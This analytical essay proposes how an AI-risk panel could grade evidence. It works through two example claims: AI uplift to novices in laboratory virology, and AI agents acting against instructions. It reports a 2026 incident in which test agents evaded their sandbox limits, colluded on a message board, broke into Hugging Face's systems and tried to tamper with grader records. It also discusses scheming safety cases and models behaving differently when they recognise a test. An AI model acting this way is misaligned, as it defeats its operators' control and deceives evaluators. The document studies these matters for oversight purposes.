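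A panel that revises only once a year will leave some findings out of date for months. If it reacts to every new paper, readers will stop paying attention and companies may time their announcements to influence it. It can avoid both problems by marking a finding "under review" quickly and changing the grade more slowly. The triggers below, and their deadlines, are one possible schedule:

| Trigger | Immediate step | Decision due |
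|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a plausible factual error | Mark the sentence within three days | 2 weeks |
| A result meets the condition that the members said would change their minds | Mark the finding and send the result to two outside reviewers | 6 weeks |
| A journal retracts a source, or a company releases evidence it had withheld | List every finding that relies on it | 6 weeks |
| New models clearly outperform the ones that researchers tested | State that the finding covers only the older models | 8 weeks |
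| A serious incident occurs | Publish the known facts, marked provisional | 3 months |
| Nothing happens for a year | Give the finding a new date only after someone has checked it | Next annual report |

The same deadlines should apply whether a change would make AI look safer or more dangerous. Otherwise the schedule would be biased. Buck and colleagues imagine AI agents that continuously screen new research for the IPCC and keep a log for authors to check. An AI panel could use such agents to spot triggers, but its members should decide the grades because they are accountable for them.

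### How to log a change of grade

The UN Panel has made a good start with its first brief. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that it will post new versions at the same web link and list the old ones below. But a list of versions doesn't explain why a finding changed, and the reason matters a great deal to readers:

| Change | Main reason |
|---|---|
| IPCC withdraws the 2035 date for Himalayan glaciers, 2010 | The original was wrong |
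| IARC moves coffee from Group 2B to Group 3, 2016 | Better evidence |
| IARC moves an ingredient of nylon from Group 4 to Group 3, 2019 | New rules |
| NTP replaces "presumed hazard" with a finding above 1.5 milligrams per litre, 2024 | A narrower claim |
| British officials go from seeing no comparable rise in AI-assisted attacks to "a marked rise", autumn 2026 | The world probably changed |

The last kind of change is rare for chemicals but will be common for AI. A panel that reported no rise in attacks in September and a rise in November may have been right both times, if attacks rose in between. If the panel doesn't record this in its log, critics will assume the September finding was a mistake, and the panel will be tempted to delay its next revision.

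Each entry in the log should give the old and new grades, their dates, the reason, the evidence that made the difference and the number of members who agreed. It should also name any other findings that depend on the one that changed. For coffee, a short entry might have read as follows (the last sentence is invented):

> In May 2016, we moved coffee drinking from Group 2B, where we had placed it in 1991, to Group 3 because better evidence had become available. Studies that allowed more fully for smoking found no consistent link with bladder cancer. This change does not cover very hot drinks, which we classify separately. We would reconsider if several large studies found more bladder cancer among coffee drinkers who had never smoked.

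## Two AI claims graded step by step

This section takes two claims about AI through the whole procedure, from the question to the minority note. The first is that AI help lets novices do dangerous laboratory biology. The second is that AI agents can pursue goals against their operators' instructions outside a laboratory test. The grades are illustrative, and no panel has issued or endorsed them.

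### Three evidence streams for AI

Cancer assessors grade human, animal and mechanistic evidence separately. The nearest equivalents for AI are:

- outcomes among people and in deployment, such as trials of people using AI, incident reports and payroll records
- controlled tests of models, which show what a model can do or how it behaves under set conditions
- evidence of mechanism, such as how training produces a behaviour, or where in a task novices get stuck

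A study's stream depends on what it measures. A trial in which people try to grow cells with AI help belongs in the first stream, while a study in which people use AI to answer exam questions belongs in the second because its result is a test score.

Each stream gets one of IARC's grades for human evidence: sufficient, limited or inadequate. The overall grade then follows from a table:

| Overall grade | Minimum evidence |
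|---|---|
| Established | Sufficient from outcomes |
| Probable | Limited from outcomes, and sufficient in another stream |
| Possible | Limited from outcomes, or sufficient in one other stream, or limited in both others |
| Not classifiable | Anything less |

This method is crude, but a more exact one has disappointed the people who tried it. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not do severe harm by secretly working against its developer. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for narrow claims about the tests and only weak support for the matching claims about deployment. They published these verdicts in words because the numbers would have been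 highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. They found that the exercise made them examine the evidence closely, but that its outputs were "not directly useful".

### Claim one: novices and dangerous biology

A good question is whether novices with AI are more likely to complete the laboratory work needed to make a virus than novices with only the internet. The broader question of whether AI can help is too easy, because almost any tool helps some novice a little.

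*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this so far. From June to August 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

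Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks. Three of the five tasks together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was therefore 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The difference was not significant, but "AI makes no difference" would be a much stronger claim than the data support. If 66 in every 1,000 novices succeed without AI, the interval allows a wide range of true effects:

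| True effect of AI | Successes per 1,000 novices with AI | Inside the interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts success by three-quarters | 16 | Yes, barely |
| None | 66 | Yes |
| Doubles success | 132 | Yes |
| Multiplies success by 2.6 | 171 | Yes, barely |
| Triples success | 197 | No |

Before the trial, Hong and colleagues had assumed that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it, a ratio of 2.1. The result doesn't exclude that ratio, but it does exclude a gain of 21.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from the completion rates puts the true difference with AI between 9 points worse and 6 points better. The ratio probably matters more for public safety, because few novices outside the trial would have a stocked laboratory, so far fewer than 6.6% would succeed on their own.

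The trial had too few successes to detect anything but a very large effect. The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13 for a significant result. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have detected the effect only 36% of the time.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session, but excluding the others can undo the balance created by random assignment. The researchers also tracked 22 stages across the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the stage in 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied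 success at a typical task by 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after they had seen how few people finished.

The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers founded, helped fund the trial. It had a seat on the advisory board that approved publication, but no authority over the trial's design.

For the question as framed, the evidence from outcomes is inadequate.

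### Better answers, but not clearly better laboratory work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect from a study done entirely on computers. In it, 57 novices attempted hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four question sets that allowed the comparison.

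The two studies are compatible, because carrying out a procedure takes more than answering questions about it correctly. But they show how far wrong a panel could go if it treated a test score as a measure of laboratory skill. The computer study also has weaknesses, since only ten people answered all the written and multiple-choice questions and everyone knew whether they had AI. The evidence from controlled tests is therefore limited for this claim, although it would be sufficient for the narrower claim that AI helps novices answer biology questions.

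The evidence of mechanism is also limited. In the laboratory trial, the models gave usable instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes in more specialised design work, and novices would struggle to notice them. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show manual technique. This suggests why AI might help people start a task without helping them finish it.

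All of this evidence is old by AI standards. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The computer study used models of the same generation, so it is no guide to later ones. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of the models released since.

Under GRADE, assessors would lower the certainty because the evidence is indirect, but the rating would not show the likely direction of the error. Here, the evidence probably underestimates how much AI helps now. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built for biology make fewer of the mistakes that held participants back, and that novices are likely to get better at using AI. A lack of hands-on skill may remain an obstacle for longer.

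| Item | Entry, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Outcomes | Inadequate |
| Controlled tests | Limited |
| Mechanism | Limited |
| Overall grade | Possible |
| Confidence | Low: little evidence, and the two main studies measured different things |
| Likelihood, mid-2025 models | 50–85% that they raised novices' chance of completing the core tasks at all |
| Likelihood, current models | None given, because no trial has measured it |

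The 50–85% range is based on the pooled model, which gave a 78% chance that AI raised completion of the core tasks. The range is wide because another reasonable model could have given a different figure. It expresses the chance of any improvement in completion, however small, not the chance that a novice will make a virus.

A minority note might read as follows (the members are invented):

> Members C and D would grade this claim "probable" because they consider progress through the task stages limited evidence from outcomes, and the computer study sufficient evidence from tests. They would accept "possible" if a trial of current models, large enough to detect a doubling of success, found no gain. The majority replies that the analysis of stages was exploratory, and that the computer study tested question answering, which is too far from laboratory work to count as sufficient evidence.

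The dissenters, C and D, would have to change two grades to raise the claim above "possible". Persuading the others about the laboratory trial alone wouldn't be enough, so a reader can see that the dispute isn't only about the trial.

The trial they ask for is feasible but large. If 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, researchers would need roughly 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. A longer trial might need fewer people, because more of them would have time to succeed. A significant gain would raise the outcome evidence to at least "limited", and probably to "sufficient" if a second team replicated the result.

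### Claim two: agents acting against instructions

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many got around both restrictions, shared what they found on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face's systems. No person directed the individual steps.

Yoshua Bengio said when the UN Panel released its brief that the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI). That is only half right. Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents began inside a test, and OpenAI was running it with fewer safeguards than it uses for the public. The claim therefore has to be split in two:

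- A: Can AI agents act against their instructions in ways that affect real systems outside a test?
- B: Do they do this in ordinary use, with normal safeguards on?

The best outside evidence on claim A is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that the instructions clearly stated the permitted way to solve each task. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment but joined anyway.

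The agents seem to have been mainly trying to cheat on the test. They believed that an automated grader would check how they had reached their answers, and they hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI had not set up that check.

METR's access was limited. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could remove non-public information, though METR reported no important redactions beyond those it marked. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models in the attack. They said they could not rule out that the model had misled them. For that reason, a panel should be cautious about METR's finer conclusions on motive. The evidence for the break-in itself doesn't depend on those conclusions, because OpenAI and Hugging Face both disclosed it.

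One verified case is enough to show that something can happen. The outcome evidence for A is therefore sufficient, so A is "established" under the table. B needs evidence from ordinary use, which this incident can't provide.

### The company's own tests and explanation

Most of the evidence in the other two streams comes from the developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, built after the incident, of how often a model attacks the systems around it while attempting the same set of tasks. The rate fell by as much as a hundredfold or more when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT. This is encouraging for B, but the ratio alone doesn't show how often the behaviour still happens. For example, after a fall from 50% to 0.5%, it would still happen in one run in 200.

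OpenAI also looked for a cause in a training run that contributed to the main model. It found that attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems became more frequent, and that training had rewarded some of them. Unauthorised messages between agents also became more frequent. The company says only that the rewards "may have contributed". METR did not examine the training, so nobody outside OpenAI has checked this explanation. Both streams of evidence are limited for both A and B.

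The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI drew on both companies' disclosures, METR's work and wider research. It concluded that greater capability can help misaligned systems (those whose goals conflict with what people intended) find loopholes and hide what they do. This is a reasonable inference about mechanism, but the panel's brief does not count as another case because it describes the same incident as METR's report.

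### Negligence or misaligned goals?

Tucker and colleagues argue that the system did what OpenAI had built it to do. The company gave agents a fixed goal, left some of them no legitimate way to reach it, and didn't enforce its rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result.

The facts support much of this. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. OpenAI admits that in late May a team saw agents using a message board, and that its monitoring did not cover these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company failed to act on several warnings.

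The UN Panel concedes more to its critics than they suggest. In its press release, it calls the neglect of basic cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" of the incident, then raises what it considers the graver concern, that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI).

Two comparisons help to separate the explanations. When OpenAI ran a model with the public version's instructions and software, the rate of attacks fell sharply, so the company's choices mattered a great deal. But according to OpenAI, some agents on the same message board, with the same weak controls, wrote that the attack was unethical and declined to take part. Weak controls explain how agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why most of those that found the board tried to. OpenAI's choices are also relevant to why they tried, because it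 trained the agents.

Tucker and colleagues also warn against reading agents' written reasoning as if a person had written it, since a language model produces whatever text is plausible in context. A panel can still use the text without assuming a mind behind it. If an agent writes that an action is out of scope and then takes it, the instruction was evidently clear enough for the system to process, so vague wording is a poor explanation for the action.

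Part of the dispute is about remedies. The critics think legal liability already gives governments sufficient grounds to act. One of the investigators, in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. Governments can accept the same facts and take either view, so the choice does not affect the grades.

| Item | A: against instructions, affecting real systems | B: the same in ordinary use |
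|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Sufficient | Inadequate |
| Controlled tests | Limited | Limited |
| Mechanism | Limited | Limited |
| Overall grade | Established | Possible |
| Confidence | High | Low |
| Likelihood | Not needed: it has happened | None given |

Claim B has no likelihood because the incident can't supply a rate. The 700 agents are statistically closer to one event than to 700, because they read one another's messages and about 95% of those involved were copies of a single model. METR found that more than 90% of the agents already established on the message board joined the attack. That may show how quickly the behaviour spread there, but it doesn't show how often an agent working alone would have started it.

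The critics' case would make a useful minority note (the members are invented, and the argument is adapted from theirs):

> Members E and F accept that agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. They reject the description "against their instructions" because the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had set and OpenAI did not enforce its limits. They would withdraw this objection if agents with solvable tasks and a clear way to give up still attacked outside systems at a similar rate. The majority replies that the instructions ruled out other methods and that many agents noted this before going ahead. The majority would lower the grade if fuller records showed that the agents had permission.

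OpenAI or an outside tester could run the experiment needed for E and F. For B, a single well-documented case in ordinary use, with normal safeguards on, would be enough to show that it happens. To estimate how often it happens, a panel would also need reports from many companies, including counts of the agents that ran without trouble.

### Where the comparison with cancer and climate breaks down

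A cancer researcher who doubts a result can buy the same chemical and repeat the experiment. But OpenAI has, for understandable reasons, deactivated the main model in the Hugging Face incident and closed it to research. METR could not query it even during the investigation, so nobody outside OpenAI is likely to reproduce the behaviour in the same model. The biology trial has a milder version of this problem, because a team repeating it today would probably use newer models and so answer a different question.

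Assessors can apply findings about an old AI model to a new one only if they can argue that the two are alike in relevant ways. IARC does something similar when it classifies an agent based on its membership of a class of known carcinogens. An AI panel could group models by developer and training method, but two versions released months apart may behave differently despite their similar names.

AI agents, unlike rats, can also recognise that they are in an experiment. The agents in the July incident wrote a great deal about how the test would score them, and tried to tamper with the records they thought a grader would read. This could skew the finding either way. Agents that recognise a test might behave worse than usual because they treat it as a game to win, or better than usual because they expect someone to be watching.

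Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in five has a dangerous tendency and a test reveals it four times out of five. A clean result would lower the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to about 5%. But if half of the dangerous models that would otherwise be caught recognise the test and behave well, a clean result lowers the chance only to 13%. Repeating the test would not help much if the same models recognised it each time. A panel should ask testers whether the model appeared to notice the test, and give a clean result less weight if so.

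AI studies also depend on the same few systems. Both biology studies used models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including several of the same models. If these models shared a weakness in 2025, it would have affected both studies. Climate science has a similar problem because some climate models share code, but scientists can check them all against the same measured temperatures. An AI panel should count the separately developed models that support a finding as well as the papers.

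The greatest difference may be that an AI system's behaviour depends so heavily on how someone deploys it. Chemical assessors face a similar problem, as when farmers' glyphosate products differed from the pure ingredient. But OpenAI's later test suggests that a developer may be able to make a model roughly a hundred times safer by rewriting a page of instructions and changing the software around it, which a factory can't do with its weedkiller. The developer can also reverse the change overnight.

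Safeguards vary just as much between studies. They were off in the laboratory trial and on in the computer study, where Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting information that could be misused. A grade should therefore apply to a model together with its tools, instructions and safeguards, and lapse when any of these changes substantially. If anyone can download a model's weights, the panel should also grade the model without safeguards, because users can remove them.
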